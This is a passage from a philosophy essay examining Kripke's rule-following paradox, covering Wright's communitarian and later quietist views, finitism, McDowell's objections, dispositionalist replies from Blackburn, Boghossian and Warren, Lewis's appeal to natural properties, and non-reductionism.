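The argument looks weakest in the part about the woman on her own. She can't tell a faithful verdict from an unfaithful one, but it doesn't follow that there is no difference between them. McDowell traces this inference to anti-realism about language, here the principle that people understand a distinction only if they could show in their behaviour that they grasp it. Someone who rejects the principle can say that she is either faithful to her pattern or not, even if she never finds out which. By 1984, Wright thought he had relied too heavily on anti-realist premises and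 hoped that the argument could work with fewer, though he still accepted the general framework.

Without those premises, Wright has to rely on the difficulty the quus puzzle raised. Anyone who insists that the woman has a pattern has to explain what gives it to her. That is a good challenge, but someone may still meet it. Wright also has to hold that only a community can give the word "mistake" a use, even though the community has no more of a pattern to conform to than the individual does.

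### What the argument is meant to answer

Kripke's sceptic asks which rule someone is following, while Wright's 1980 argument is about what settles a rule's requirements in advance. In *Rule-Following Without Reasons* (2007), Wright calls this the constitutive question and distinguishes it from the question of how people can tell what a rule requires in each case.

Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, uses Wittgenstein's pupil to pose the constitutive question. If the pupil has grasped the rule "add 2" and no other, what makes 1002, rather than 1004, the number the rule requires after 1000?

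Wright doesn't think we can remove the puzzle by replying that this is simply what the rule is, much as a triangle has three sides because it is a triangle. Anybody can make a triangle by drawing one, but it is unclear how people could make something that already contains instructions for an open range of situations they never thought about.

Wright's 2007 paper considers two obvious answers to the question of what makes a new application of a rule correct, and finds both uncomfortable. The platonist holds that what people ought to say is independent even of what a whole community of attentive, clear-headed speakers would say. This makes it hard to explain where such requirements come from and how anyone finds out about them. The communitarian bases correctness on other people's assessments, which turns it into "a kind of marching in step". In 1989 Wright had proposed a middle position on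 the meanings of new sentences, that a sentence means what competent speakers take it to mean under good conditions. A community can then get the meaning wrong when conditions are bad, but a sentence can't have a meaning that everyone's best judgment would miss. The 2007 paper instead explores refusing the question.

### Three views that sound alike

The claim that being right is keeping in step with other people can mean at least three things, and people who defend or attack it often switch between them.

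On the majority theory, which one might call the *reduction*, the correct answer is the one the community gives or would give. Kripke disclaimed this theory. It isn't strictly irrealism about rules, because it holds that a fact makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, even if that fact is only about agreement. *Rules, Communities and Judgements* (Zalabardo 1989) defends a version of it.

The *licence view* is Kripke's sceptical solution, on which agreement only entitles people to call an answer correct. Zalabardo thinks this isn't enough. Suppose Smith says that Jones means addition, and Kripke gives the conditions under which Smith may say so. If those conditions also specify what Smith is attributing to Jones, then he is attributing agreement with the community, and the licence view has become the reduction. If they don't, what Smith is attributing remains unexplained, and the sceptic's complaint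 that the notion of meaning makes no sense still stands. A defender of Kripke will reply that asking what is attributed, beyond when and why people say it, is asking for truth conditions again. That seems a fair reply for someone who has given up explaining why any answer is correct.

*Finitism* is the most radical of the three. It is the view of the sociologists of science Barry Barnes and David Bloor, and is unrelated to the mathematical finitism that rejects infinite sets. On their account, a community has at any moment a finite stock of past applications of a word. A new case resembles those applications in some respects and differs from them in others, and nothing in the stock determines which respects matter. When European zoologists first examined the platypus, they found an animal with fur and a bill, and later learned that it lays eggs. A finitist holds that their past use of "mammal"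 neither included nor excluded the animal, and that there was no correct answer until they reached a verdict and it joined the stock. People usually make such decisions without noticing.

*Normativity and Community* describes a central premise of communitarian theories of knowledge, that rules and standards of correctness can exist only within communities. Someone could accept this premise and still think that a community's rule, once in place, settles cases the community hasn't reached, but a finitist has to deny that it does.

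Wright's argument doesn't fit neatly into any one of these views. He asks an individual to agree with what the community's members would assent to if consulted, which sounds like the reduction. But his claim that the community itself "just goes" is much closer to finitism.

### A sum that nobody has done

If no person or machine has ever added two particular million-digit numbers, does their sum already have a correct answer? A person adding one column of digits every second, eight hours a day, would need about five weeks to work it out.

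Almost everyone would say that a sum of two long numbers has a correct result even if nobody knows what it is. Adding them requires only small, familiar steps. In each column one adds two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only two hundred different steps, and a schoolchild has done them all. If each step has a correct result, then so does the whole sum.

The finitist has to say that the sum has no correct answer yet. For now, there are only the two numbers and some people with a well-drilled habit. If someone objects that the sum consists of small, familiar steps, a finitist can answer that Wittgenstein's pupil had also taken hundreds of small steps, adding 2 each time, before he wrote 1004 after 1000. Adding 7 and 8 in column 400,000 is a new application of what people learned at school, and the question is whether writing 5 and carrying 1 there counts as doing the same thing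 again. This reply is consistent, but it makes the length of the sum irrelevant, because if past use doesn't settle how to add 7 and 8 in column 400,000, it doesn't settle how to add them on tomorrow's grocery bill either.

For someone who holds the licence view, the question is whether people are entitled to say that the sum has a correct answer. They are, because people who do arithmetic say that every such sum has exactly one answer, and they would correct a child who said otherwise. But nobody is yet entitled to say what the answer is. The entitlement to say that there is one comes from how people talk about sums in general, not from anything about the two numbers.

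The reduction gives different results depending on whether correctness requires actual agreement or only the agreement people would reach. Nobody has agreed on anything about this sum, so if actual agreement is necessary, there is no answer yet, as in finitism. If it is enough that people would agree, the sum may well have an answer already, but the defender has to explain how they would come to agree. Someone who slips once in ten thousand columns will make about a hundred mistakes in a million, and two such people will almost certainly get different totals. They would agree only after comparing their work and rechecking the columns where they differed. The defender cannot say that this process continues until they get the right answer, because the right answer is supposed to be whatever the process leads to.

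Zalabardo seems committed to saying that the sum has an answer, at least for now. He holds that our shared inclinations, rather than any one person's, determine the result of a multiplication, which is the result people reach when "we do this and that" with the numbers. He adds that when no beings who have mastered the technique remain, the question of what the result is "will simply lack sense". The same should apply to addition. On this account, the two numbers have a sum today, but if human beings die out before anyone works it out, it will no longer make sense to ask what it is. Numbers too long for anyone to add in a lifetime are as much a problem for this account as for the majority theory.

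The version of the reduction that says the correct answer is the one people would agree on comes closest to what people ordinarily believe about the sum. But it relies on what people are disposed to do, so it has the same problems as any other view that relies on dispositions.

### The cost

Numbers are an easy example because many people are willing to believe that humans help make arithmetic what it is. Fewer would say the same about a boulder on the Pacific floor that nobody has ever seen, which is either granite or not, regardless of what anyone thinks.

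McDowell argues that if we give up ratification-independence, we must also give up the thought that a boulder nobody has examined can still be granite. For it to be granite, "it is granite" must be the correct thing to say about it even if nobody ever says it. The word "granite" must therefore have a pattern of correct use that already extends to the boulder. A pattern that exists only as far as people have ratified it doesn't extend to a boulder nobody has examined. McDowell calls the result "a kind of idealism", and Dodd calls it empirical idealism.

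According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (1998), Wright believed that truth can be objective only if meaning is. On this view, if meaning is not objective, no truth is. Philosophers often want to say that geology is objective in a way that judgments about what is funny are not, but they could then no longer explain the difference in terms of objective truth.

A defender might reply that the boulder is there, with its crystals arranged as they are, and people only decide what to call it. That reply uses the words "crystal" and "arranged", and applying them to an unseen boulder raises the same question. Zalabardo doubts that anyone can make sense of facts independent of all concepts, and doubts that such facts would be of any use if they could. He therefore accepts the consequence that how the world is depends, "at a deeper level", on how people are inclined to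 act. The world people describe is still objective, on his view, in the sense that no individual can make something so just by thinking it.

Zalabardo thinks this view has a compensating advantage. If a word had a pattern of correct use wholly independent of everyone's inclinations, everyone's use could have been drifting away from it for years, and no possible test would show it. On his account, that fear makes no sense, because there is nothing for people's shared inclinations to drift away from. Anyone already troubled by such sceptical worries may count that as a gain. Others will think he has made error impossible by removing what people could be wrong about.

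### McDowell's objection

Wright wanted his account to allow for mistakes by individuals, but McDowell argues that it can't. On that account, at the most basic level, people of one species with similar training make similar noises when they see similar things, and feel comfortable doing so. Nothing makes one noise right for the group and another wrong. McDowell asks why anybody should describe them as calling things yellow, when they might be engaged in "brute meaningless sounding off". Someone who makes a different noise is out of step with the others, but no more mistaken than a man who yawns when nobody else in the room does. Other people's disapproval would explain why each person feels bound by rules, but it would not show that anyone is bound by them.

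McDowell also adapts an example from Wittgenstein. A man is told to bring a yellow flower, and he justifies his choice by saying that this flower gave him a feeling of satisfaction after he heard the order. The obvious reply is that nobody asked him for a flower that would give him that feeling. In McDowell's version, the man says instead that all the bystanders approved of the flower. McDowell thinks the same reply works here, because the order was for a yellow flower, not for one the bystanders would approve of.

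Zalabardo's version of the view has a reply to the flower example. The order was about the flower's colour, and shared inclinations only give "yellow" its meaning. The man who cites the bystanders has confused what the word is about with what gives it its meaning. McDowell anticipates this kind of reply and thinks it only postpones the hard question of how anyone can call a flower yellow at all if there are no norms at the most basic level.

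The best reply to that question also comes from Zalabardo's paper, though he doesn't mention McDowell. People who add produce matching answers, but they also hold one another to their answers. When Smith takes Jones to be adding, he treats his own inclination as a standard for Jones, so that "I get 125" becomes "Jones should get 125". Jones does the same to Smith. Either man's answer can be rejected when the two conflict, so Smith can be wrong when he is drunk or has a damaged brain. Nobody treats other people's yawns like this, which is why an unusual answer is a mistake and an unusual yawn isn't.

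Chess makes the reply more attractive. No higher law requires bishops to move diagonally, and chess players as a group are neither right nor wrong to have adopted the rule. Yet a player who moves a bishop straight ahead really breaks it. So members of a community can make real mistakes even when there is no standard by which the community as a whole is right or wrong.

The comparison with chess works only up to a point. Chess players were free to choose their rule, but most people would say that the rule, once chosen, determined which moves were legal in positions that had never come up before. Wright denied this for words and sums. On his view, a community has no independent standard to meet when it chooses a practice or when it judges a new case. If somebody is the first to describe the turquoise cup, or the first to add the two long numbers, then on a finitist view there is nothing yet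 for the answer to be out of step with, so the first person can't be mistaken. The reduction with "would" does better, since the first person's answer may differ from the one others would settle on. But it needs facts about what people would say in cases they have never met, and McDowell can ask why those facts should bind anyone.

His objection therefore seems to succeed against finitism about new cases, but it does not clearly succeed against the reduction. It also doesn't restore the ordinary view on its own. McDowell holds that correct use can extend beyond what anyone has ratified, though not entirely by itself. Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, suspects that this position returns to platonism, and Dodd finds another kind of idealism in it.

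### Where Wright ended up

By 2007 Wright himself was calling it a "fatal simplification" to say that a rule requires whatever people take it to require. He writes that if the requirement in a given case consists of the community's reaction to that case, nothing is left of the idea of a requirement. He also points out that ordinary practice allows that people may agree because of ignorance or a mistake, and that Wittgenstein explicitly denied that "same" means what most people take to be the same.

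He now reads Wittgenstein as a quietist, who thinks the constitutive question needs no answer because it rests on a false picture. In that picture, a person consults what the rule requires and then acts on it. This fits well with a chess player wondering whether to castle. She knows the general rule that one may castle if the king and the rook haven't moved and certain other conditions hold. She sees that the conditions hold and concludes that she may castle.

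Wright tries the same form on the word "red". The rule would have to be that if a thing is such-and-such, one may call it red, and only "red" can replace "such-and-such". A speaker could use this rule only if she had the concept of red before she learned the word, but Wittgenstein thought that people acquire such concepts by learning to speak. In the 2012 paper Wright adds that drawing a conclusion from a rule seems to mean following a further rule, a rule of inference. If following a rule always meant drawing a conclusion from one, nobody could follow any rule without first following another.

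On Wright's account, people in the simplest cases act without being guided by any knowledge of what the rule requires. Knowing the rule for "red" is just being able to use the word. Wright infers that no special facts about requirements underlie that ability, so platonists and communitarians have no such facts to disagree about. He doesn't deny that people know what their rules require. He presents this position as Wittgenstein's and admits that it goes "deeply against the grain".

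The inference seems too quick. Dodd, criticising McDowell, distinguishes between how a person gets from a rule to its application and what makes that application correct. His distinction also applies to Wright's argument. A child can write 5 and carry 1 without consulting anything, and one can still ask why 5 was the right digit.

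## The view that a speaker's dispositions, or similarities in the world, fix the rule

One answer to why 5 was the right digit is that the child was already disposed to write it. People have many more dispositions than they ever act on, just as a glass can be fragile without anyone dropping it. Dispositionalists hold that a speaker's dispositions to use a word make it mean what it does. In its simplest form, the view about "+" is:

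A speaker means the function *f* by "+" if and only if, for any numbers x and y, the speaker is disposed to answer "x + y" with *f*(x, y).

The view is attractive because dispositions extend to new cases. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, imagines people who use the word "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe. They come across a hue none of them has seen before, and their past use of the word doesn't settle whether it is karatakai. But they may have been disposed all along to call it that, and if so, a dispositionalist can say that this was already correct. The woman who had never added a number as large as 57 was likewise disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 before anyone asked her. Her dispositions therefore rule out quus as Kripke first defined it, which her past answers couldn't do.

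One of Kripke's three objections, the finitude problem, is that nobody is disposed to answer sums with extremely large numbers. Reading out a number with ten billion digits at one digit a second would take more than three hundred years, so anyone asked to add two of them would die before hearing the whole question. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for all numbers people can handle and gives 5 for the rest. People's dispositions then fit both functions equally well.

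The error problem is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds the 9s, writes down the 8 of 18, adds the 1s and answers 28. Most people would say he is adding badly. But according to the formula, he means a different function, addition without carrying, and his answer is correct.

Kripke's remaining objection, the normativity problem, is that the formula describes what a speaker *will* say and not what she *should* say.

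### Sums too long for anyone to do

Blackburn doubts Kripke's claim that a person's dispositions cover only a limited range of sums. A brittle glass would break if someone struck it against a rock on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Blackburn suggests, a person's dispositions can give a sense to "the answer I would accept" for a sum he will never finish. It is the answer he would reach by repeating procedures he is disposed to use, whether or not he is disposed to repeat them that many times. Blackburn compares the worry that the person would start adding differently with huge numbers to the worry that the glass is "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except in some untested place. He takes this to be a general doubt about dispositions, not a special problem about meaning.

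In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) agrees that a finite object can have endlessly many dispositions, but denies that a person's disposition to add is like a glass's disposition to break. We can imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri just by imagining it somewhere else, but to imagine Jones adding numbers of any size, we have to imagine him with far greater mental powers than he has. Similarly, a Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a Bentley at full speed, even though it could if it had a much more powerful engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the same point by supposing that some sums would require "a brain the size of the universe". Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess if he had such a brain, but this doesn't give him the potential to become world champion.

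Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with so much extra brain matter would do. He might go insane or start to quadd. Boghossian thinks this shows only that we can't yet say whether the enlarged Jones would give the sum. The comparison with the Golf is the better reply, because it makes the enlarged Jones's answer irrelevant.

In 2020, the philosopher Jared Warren proposed a solution that leaves Jones's brain as it is. As Guardo explains it, someone who can't do a whole sum may still be disposed to do each of its steps, which are the same few that schoolchildren learn, however long the numbers are. Suppose Jones is so slow that he would die before he reached the fourteenth column of 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825. He is still disposed to add the 1 and the 3 in that column if somebody shows them to him. Warren says that a person with all these linked dispositions has a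 *composite disposition* to give the sum.

Guardo finds this promising, and it is clearly better than imagining a bigger brain. But someone who meant the redefined quus could handle each column just as Jones does, and deny only that the columns together give the answer when the numbers are very long. Warren therefore still needs a fact about Jones that makes the combined columns his answer, however long the numbers are. Saying that Jones simply follows this procedure doesn't supply that fact, because following a procedure is following a rule, and his dispositions were supposed to explain rule-following.

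C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested in 1998 that Jones has a disposition to treat all numbers in the same way, and that only his ability to take them in is limited. Boghossian replies that the part of the brain responsible for this disposition will eventually break down, and that its behavior until then fits more than one procedure, a difficulty that also arises for machines.

A dispositionalist could concede that Jones's "+" doesn't distinguish addition from functions that differ from it only for numbers too large for anyone to handle. This would make no difference to any grocery bill, and some words and orders clearly are unsettled in this way. In an example Boghossian takes from Stephen Schiffer, a photographer says "Stand over there!", but nothing in his mind fixes the exact boundary of the place he means. Boghossian concludes that if only the facts studied by natural science fix what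 people mean, then what they mean by "+" is indeterminate. This is a more serious problem in mathematics, because almost all the numbers that Goldbach's Conjecture covers are too large for anyone to handle. If nothing settles what "+" means for those numbers, it is hard to see what mathematicians are trying to prove.

### Smith's mistake

For numbers that people can handle, the difficulty is to say which of their dispositions count. Blackburn counts only the answers that a person would give and *retain after investigation*. Smith may answer 28 for 19 + 19, but also be disposed to withdraw that answer once he has counted out two heaps of 19 marbles and pushed them together. This test works well for a Smith who accepts correction. But people also withdraw right answers when somebody confident contradicts them, and Blackburn would have to say which investigations count without simply choosing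 the ones that lead to the correct sum.

Warren tries to specify the right circumstances. On his account, Jones means addition by "+" if he is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside Jones is interfering with his general ability to think. For example, he isn't drunk or exhausted, and there are no strange chemicals in the air. His disposition is stable if other answers become a smaller and smaller proportion of the total as he keeps trying. Warren states these conditions without mentioning meaning, as he must, because he wants to explain what meaning is.

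Kripke had anticipated such proposals. He pointed out that someone might regularly forget to carry even when he is well rested and in a pleasant, uncluttered room. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object more generally that Jones could have the disposition Warren describes and still mean one of infinitely many other functions, so that he would be wrong whenever he gave the sum. They doubt that a description of normal situations could exclude all these functions unless it specified that Jones means addition.

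Warren has a good reply to this objection as it stands. If meaning addition *consists in* having the disposition, then nobody could have the disposition and mean something else, just as a glass of H₂O couldn't fail to be a glass of water. Miller and Sultanescu answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* that a dispositionalist must still explain why he is entitled to choose conditions that lead to addition, if he isn't already assuming that Jones means addition. This seems to be the stronger form of their objection.

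Guardo makes a similar demand in what he calls the Privilege Argument. Suppose Jones is disposed to answer 125 when he is sober and 5 when he is on LSD. He has both dispositions now, in the actual world, so a dispositionalist must explain why the sober one determines what he means. The dispositionalist can't say that it gives the right answer, because which answer is right depends on what Jones means. Calling his sober condition "ideal" doesn't help much either, since "ideal" can be defined in several ways and the dispositionalist would have to justify choosing one. According to Guardo, even if Warren's favoured dispositions match addition perfectly, Warren has shown only that *if* those dispositions determine meaning, then people mean roughly what they think they mean.

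Warren could say that biology, not arithmetic, determines which conditions are normal. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, gives the example of oxygen, which affects people's answers though nobody would say it interferes with their thinking. Warren can explain this by pointing out that human minds evolved in the presence of oxygen. Berg isn't sure how persuasive this is. Even if it works, biology can't help with the finitude problem, because, as Boghossian says, it is hard to see why evolution would select for particular dispositions towards numbers people could never reach.

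Berg also argues that the stability condition is too weak. Suppose Jones works out the same sum repeatedly, and let *temporal quadding* be the rule of quadding on prime-numbered attempts and adding on all others. If Jones always gives the sum, he breaks this rule only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes make up 25% of the first 100 numbers but fewer than 8% of the first million, and the proportion tends towards zero. So by this test, Jones is stably disposed both to add and to temporally quadd. Warren could require that Jones never depart from the rule, but then he could no longer allow for occasional slips.

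Other dispositionalists change the view more drastically. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only if each word gets its meaning from a separate disposition, and that a speaker's dispositions might instead fix the meanings of all her words together. This could help with Smith, whose answer of 28 conflicts with the way he counts and with how he uses "twice" and "more". It helps less with very large numbers, which none of his dispositions cover. Guardo has since defended a form of dispositionalism himself, but his version has no standards of correctness, which the view was supposed to explain.

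### Will and should

Blackburn thinks dispositions can provide a standard for which function someone means, but he concedes to Kripke that they can't explain what it is to be *faithful* to a rule one adopted earlier. Whether this is a serious problem for dispositionalism depends on what kind of "should" we mean when we say that the woman should answer 125.

Daniel Whiting holds that the meaning of a word permits people to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, though other considerations can override both. If meaning does create obligations, a mere fact about what someone would say seems to be the wrong kind of fact to constitute meaning. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that meaning creates obligations. They accept that if "+" means addition, 125 is the correct answer to "68 + 57" and 5 is not, but deny that anyone ought to answer 125 for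 that reason alone. Someone who means addition and answers 5 as a joke has answered incorrectly, but it is hard to see how meaning addition alone obliged him not to.

Those who doubt that meaning creates obligations seem to have the better case, though their opponents may not need to win this dispute. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian describes the "normativity of meaning" as a new label for a familiar phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke himself said at a seminar in 2021 that he had only a conditional "should" in mind. The woman should answer 125 *if* she wants to use "+" as she meant it, and dispositionalists have no reason to deny that. They do have to explain why 125 is the correct use, a question they already faced with Smith and with the Jones who takes LSD.

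Boghossian adds that, even if the *concept* of meaning is normative, a disposition could still be what makes someone mean addition. Similarly, a utilitarian can accept that "good" doesn't mean "conducive to the greatest happiness" and still hold that an act is good because it promotes happiness.

He replaces Kripke's objection with one about explanation. The woman's meaning addition helps to explain why she is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57. If her meaning addition is that disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself, which nothing can do. A dispositionalist might reply that her general disposition to answer with sums explains her disposition to give this particular answer, much as a glass's fragility explains why it is liable to break on a particular floor. That reply looks adequate for 68 + 57 if she has the general disposition, but the finitude problem casts doubt on whether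 she does.

### Addition as the more natural thing to mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* concludes from the debate about rules that facts about how people use a word, however many we collect, leave its meaning open until we add a principle that says which facts about use go with which meanings. The simple dispositionalist's principle is that a sign means whatever function matches the speaker's answers, but this can't decide between two functions that match equally well.

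Boghossian uses this to raise a puzzle for anyone who still thinks Jones's dispositions settle that he means addition. If they do, then everyone with the same dispositions means addition too. A person using a sign she hadn't defined in other words could then mean the redefined quus by it only if her answers for small numbers differed from Jones's. But quus and addition agree for small numbers, so she would have to give wrong answers for quus in order to mean it. Boghossian asks what makes plus special if nobody can mean quus in this way.

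David Lewis offered an answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He thought that only some properties mark real similarities between things. Having a certain electric charge and being a sphere are perfectly natural properties in his sense. Green is less natural, but more natural than grue, the property of being green before some date and blue afterwards. When several candidates fit people's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. Lewis admitted that addition isn't perfectly natural and quaddition isn't perfectly unnatural, "but quadding is worse by a disjunction". Someone who quadds has to do one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, and since nothing about Jones amounts to an intention to do that, Jones means addition.

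Lewis's appeal to naturalness differs from the appeal to simplicity that Kripke rejected. Simplicity was supposed to be evidence about what the woman meant, whereas for Lewis the naturalness of addition is part of what makes it true that she meant addition. His answer also deals with the finitude problem without appealing to an imagined larger brain, because the similarity between short and long sums doesn't depend on whether people can do them.

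Lewis's appeal to naturalness might even help with Smith. The function that fits his answers depends on writing numbers in base ten. If he had learned to write them in base eight, 19 would be "23". Adding "23" to itself requires no carrying, so he would correctly write "46", which is 38 in base ten. A function that depends on a choice of notation looks less natural than addition. A follower of Lewis could therefore say that Smith means addition and makes mistakes, provided naturalness can outweigh a poor fit with some of his answers.

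People sometimes follow rules that are less natural than their rivals. In the Gregorian calendar, every fourth year from 1904 to 2096 is a leap year, but 2100 is not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The most natural way to continue the pattern would be to make 2100 a leap year. Lewis can allow for this because, on his view, naturalness matters only when use leaves more than one candidate rule, and the written exception is part of how people use the term "leap year".

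Lewis already used the naturalness of properties to explain similarity and laws of nature, which gives us reason to believe in it apart from the quus puzzle. It is less clear that some functions are more natural than others. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to properties in that role and to mathematical functions. Defining "natural" as whatever makes plus the right answer would name the missing fact without explaining it.

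One might try to measure naturalness by the length of a definition. Addition needs only two lines:

x + 0 = x

x + (the number after y) = the number after (x + y)

The definition of quus also needs a threshold and a special value. But this comparison assumes the ordinary meaning of "the number after". If someone counted in the usual order up to some enormous number and then swapped the next two, the same two-line definition would give him a function that agrees with addition for small numbers but differs from it for some large ones. The definition therefore favours addition only if the ordinary order of counting is already the natural one. That is very plausible, but Wittgenstein's pupil disputed it when he wrote 1004 after 1000.

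Even if addition is the more natural rule, we can ask why Jones should follow it. This is a serious difficulty on the strong view of normativity, and Carla Merino-Rajme argues that Lewis's proposal can't meet the normativity condition even if it picks out the right function. On the conditional "should", Jones should give sums because he wants to go on using "+" as he meant it, and naturalness only helps to determine what he meant. But one can still put Guardo's question to Lewis and ask why *naturalness* should settle what people mean.

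Lewis's view also makes it hard to explain how Jones knows what he means. Jones can see that 125 accords with his use of "+" without inferring it from a theory of which functions are natural. Miller and Sultanescu argue that Lewis leaves this knowledge mysterious, since Jones has no special authority on the structure of the world. Lewis could correctly reply that Jones can mean addition without knowing *why* he means it, but this doesn't explain why people are usually right about what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the complaint that, on Lewis's view, the speaker contributes too little to what she means, because the world largely determines it.

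James Shaw's version, published in 2023, keeps Lewis's idea that to add is to go on in the same way, but drops his metaphysics of natural properties. Shaw holds that people mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications" they make. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their ordinary senses. People already call number series regular or irregular, so Shaw doesn't have to extend a notion from physics to functions.

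Shaw's view depends on the terms "clearly good" and "uniform", and both need explaining. Some applications have to be good before there is anything to continue, so we need to know what makes those applications good. And the pupil thought that 1004 was the uniform continuation. If "uniform" means what most people find uniform, then what a rule requires depends on how people react, which brings Shaw close to the keeping-in-step view. If the pupil is wrong about uniformity whatever anyone thinks, then something has to make him wrong, and it is not obvious that Shaw can say what without bringing back Lewis's natural similarities. Shaw can reply that we understand "uniform" perfectly well without such an account, and for addition that is hard to deny. The reply helps less with the turquoise cup, because calling it green and calling it blue both seem to continue past use uniformly enough.

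## The view that following a rule is a basic fact, or belongs to a practice that cannot be reduced

Shaw thinks people understand "uniform" well enough without a theory of it. Other philosophers, the non-reductionists, take the same attitude to meaning. They hold that it is simply a fact that the woman means addition by "+", and that nobody can say what this fact consists in without using words like "mean", "understand" or "rule". Her dispositions fit several functions equally well, but the fact that she means addition concerns addition alone. If there is such a fact, it makes 125 the answer she should give and rules out every version of quus.

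Kripke considered this reply only briefly and thought it seemed desperate. He complained first that it leaves the woman's state mysterious. Meaning addition has no special feel, so she can't detect it as she would a headache, yet she is confident that she means addition. He thought a second difficulty was more important. Her state has to fit inside a finite mind, so it can't consist in her thinking of every sum. Kripke asked how any finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

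Colin McGinn replied in 1984 that the sceptic assumes, without saying so or defending it, that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGinn seems to have ignored Kripke's short discussion of the view that they don't. Boghossian takes that discussion into account and still finds the assumption undefended. Meaning addition by "plus" could be real without being behaviour, a disposition or a sensation. To rule this out, Kripke would have to argue that the only real facts are the ones natural science deals with, or that facts about meaning would be too strange to exist, as J. L. Mackie argued about moral facts. Boghossian thinks Kripke does neither successfully.

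Boghossian also answers the two complaints directly. People can see the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. They know at once which they are seeing, although he thinks the visual experience feels the same. So people may be able to introspect a state that has no special feel. On the complaint about finite states, everyone agreed from the start that meaning addition settles endlessly many sums. Kripke finds it baffling that a finite state could do this, but he gives no separate reason to deny it.

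These replies seem to answer Kripke, but non-reductionism has problems of its own. In later work, Boghossian argued from the finitude problem that if people mean one definite function by "+", then facts of other kinds don't settle which function it is. It would follow that two women could be physically identical and in identical surroundings, yet one could mean addition while the other meant a form of quus that differs from addition only for numbers nobody can handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites William Child for the view that non-reductionists needn't accept this, because they can deny that meaning reduces to anything else and still hold that people never differ in meaning alone. But they would then have to explain why the two women can't differ in meaning, when nothing else about them seems to rule it out.

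Boghossian applies non-reductionism only to thoughts. He finds it implausible that each word has its own basic state of meaning, since words get their meanings from speakers' beliefs and intentions in complicated ways. He says the greatest difficulty for his view is explaining how the content of a thought can have effects. Neil reaches for his glass because he believes there is wine in it, so the content of his belief helps to explain why his arm moves. If that content is something beyond the physical facts, it is hard to see what it can contribute to the movement, unless physics leaves some arm movements unexplained. Boghossian can't easily set this problem aside, because he objected to dispositionalism by arguing that meaning addition explains why the woman is disposed to answer 125.

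### McDowell on signposts and customs

McDowell thinks the sceptic's problem comes from mistakenly supposing that grasping a rule always means interpreting something, such as an instruction or an example. On his reading, Wittgenstein identified this mistake in sections 198 to 202 of the *Investigations*. McDowell doesn't try to find a special fact that would satisfy the sceptic.

Anyone who supposes that understanding a rule always means interpreting it faces an unpleasant choice. People can take any interpretation in more than one way, so either nothing determines what a rule requires, or the series of interpretations ends with one that nobody could take in a second way. Wittgenstein mocked the idea of a last interpretation, which McDowell describes as a "super-rigid" machine. Kripke saw that Wittgenstein rejected this idea and concluded that he accepted the paradox that nothing determines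 what a rule requires. McDowell replies that Wittgenstein rejected both, along with the assumption that forces the choice.

Wittgenstein uses a signpost to show how someone can follow a rule without interpreting it. Suppose a hiker comes to a fork, sees a signpost pointing left and turns left. She has learned to react to signposts this way and doesn't ask herself what the arrow might mean. Wittgenstein imagines the objection that this only explains what caused her to turn. He answers that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. For McDowell, the custom explains how a reaction can be automatic and still be correct or incorrect. If the hiker is daydreaming and turns right, she has made a mistake, even though she had no interpretation in mind.

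McDowell's view differs from the keeping-in-step view, though a custom also involves many people doing the same thing. A defender of the keeping-in-step view starts with people who react alike and tries to derive correctness from that agreement, which McDowell thinks is impossible. For McDowell, the hikers' custom is already one of *following* signposts, and describing it as a mere pattern of movements would leave out the fact that some movements are right and others wrong. People's reactions do have to match fairly well, because nobody could use signposts if hikers scattered in all directions. Similarly, chess would die out if players kept forgetting where the pieces had been. But it doesn't follow that the hikers' agreement makes left the right way to turn, any more than the players' good memories make a move legal.

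McDowell nevertheless thinks that a custom has to belong to a community. People who share a language can hear what others mean, without first hearing noises and then interpreting them. Boghossian finds no argument here that a community is needed. On the keeping-in-step view, one person isn't enough because one person has nobody to keep in step with. McDowell has given up that explanation, and he refuses to say what correctness consists in. He does warn that anyone who imagines a one-person custom may really be imagining a private interpretation. But Blackburn's islander, who learned to solve his Rubik's cube alone, needn't be interpreting anything when he turns its faces.

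Critics also complain that McDowell leaves the sceptic's question unanswered, because one can still ask what makes people's custom one of adding and not of quadding. McDowell would say that anyone who asks this is looking at the custom from outside, as a stranger to arithmetic would, and that people who take part in it know they are adding. Barry Stroud, who holds a similar view, thinks the sceptic wants something impossible, namely facts that a person could recognise before she had any language, and rules for what it is correct to say given those facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller and Sultanescu reply that one can ask what makes some uses of a word correct without demanding any of this.

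Their reply seems fair. McDowell's diagnosis deals well with the idea of an instruction engraved on the mind, which led to a regress only because the instruction needed interpreting. But it doesn't address the finitude problem, because that problem arises even if nobody has to interpret a disposition. McDowell can exclude quus only by insisting that the custom is one of adding, much as other non-reductionists insist that the woman means addition.

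### Acting on a rule without working out what it requires

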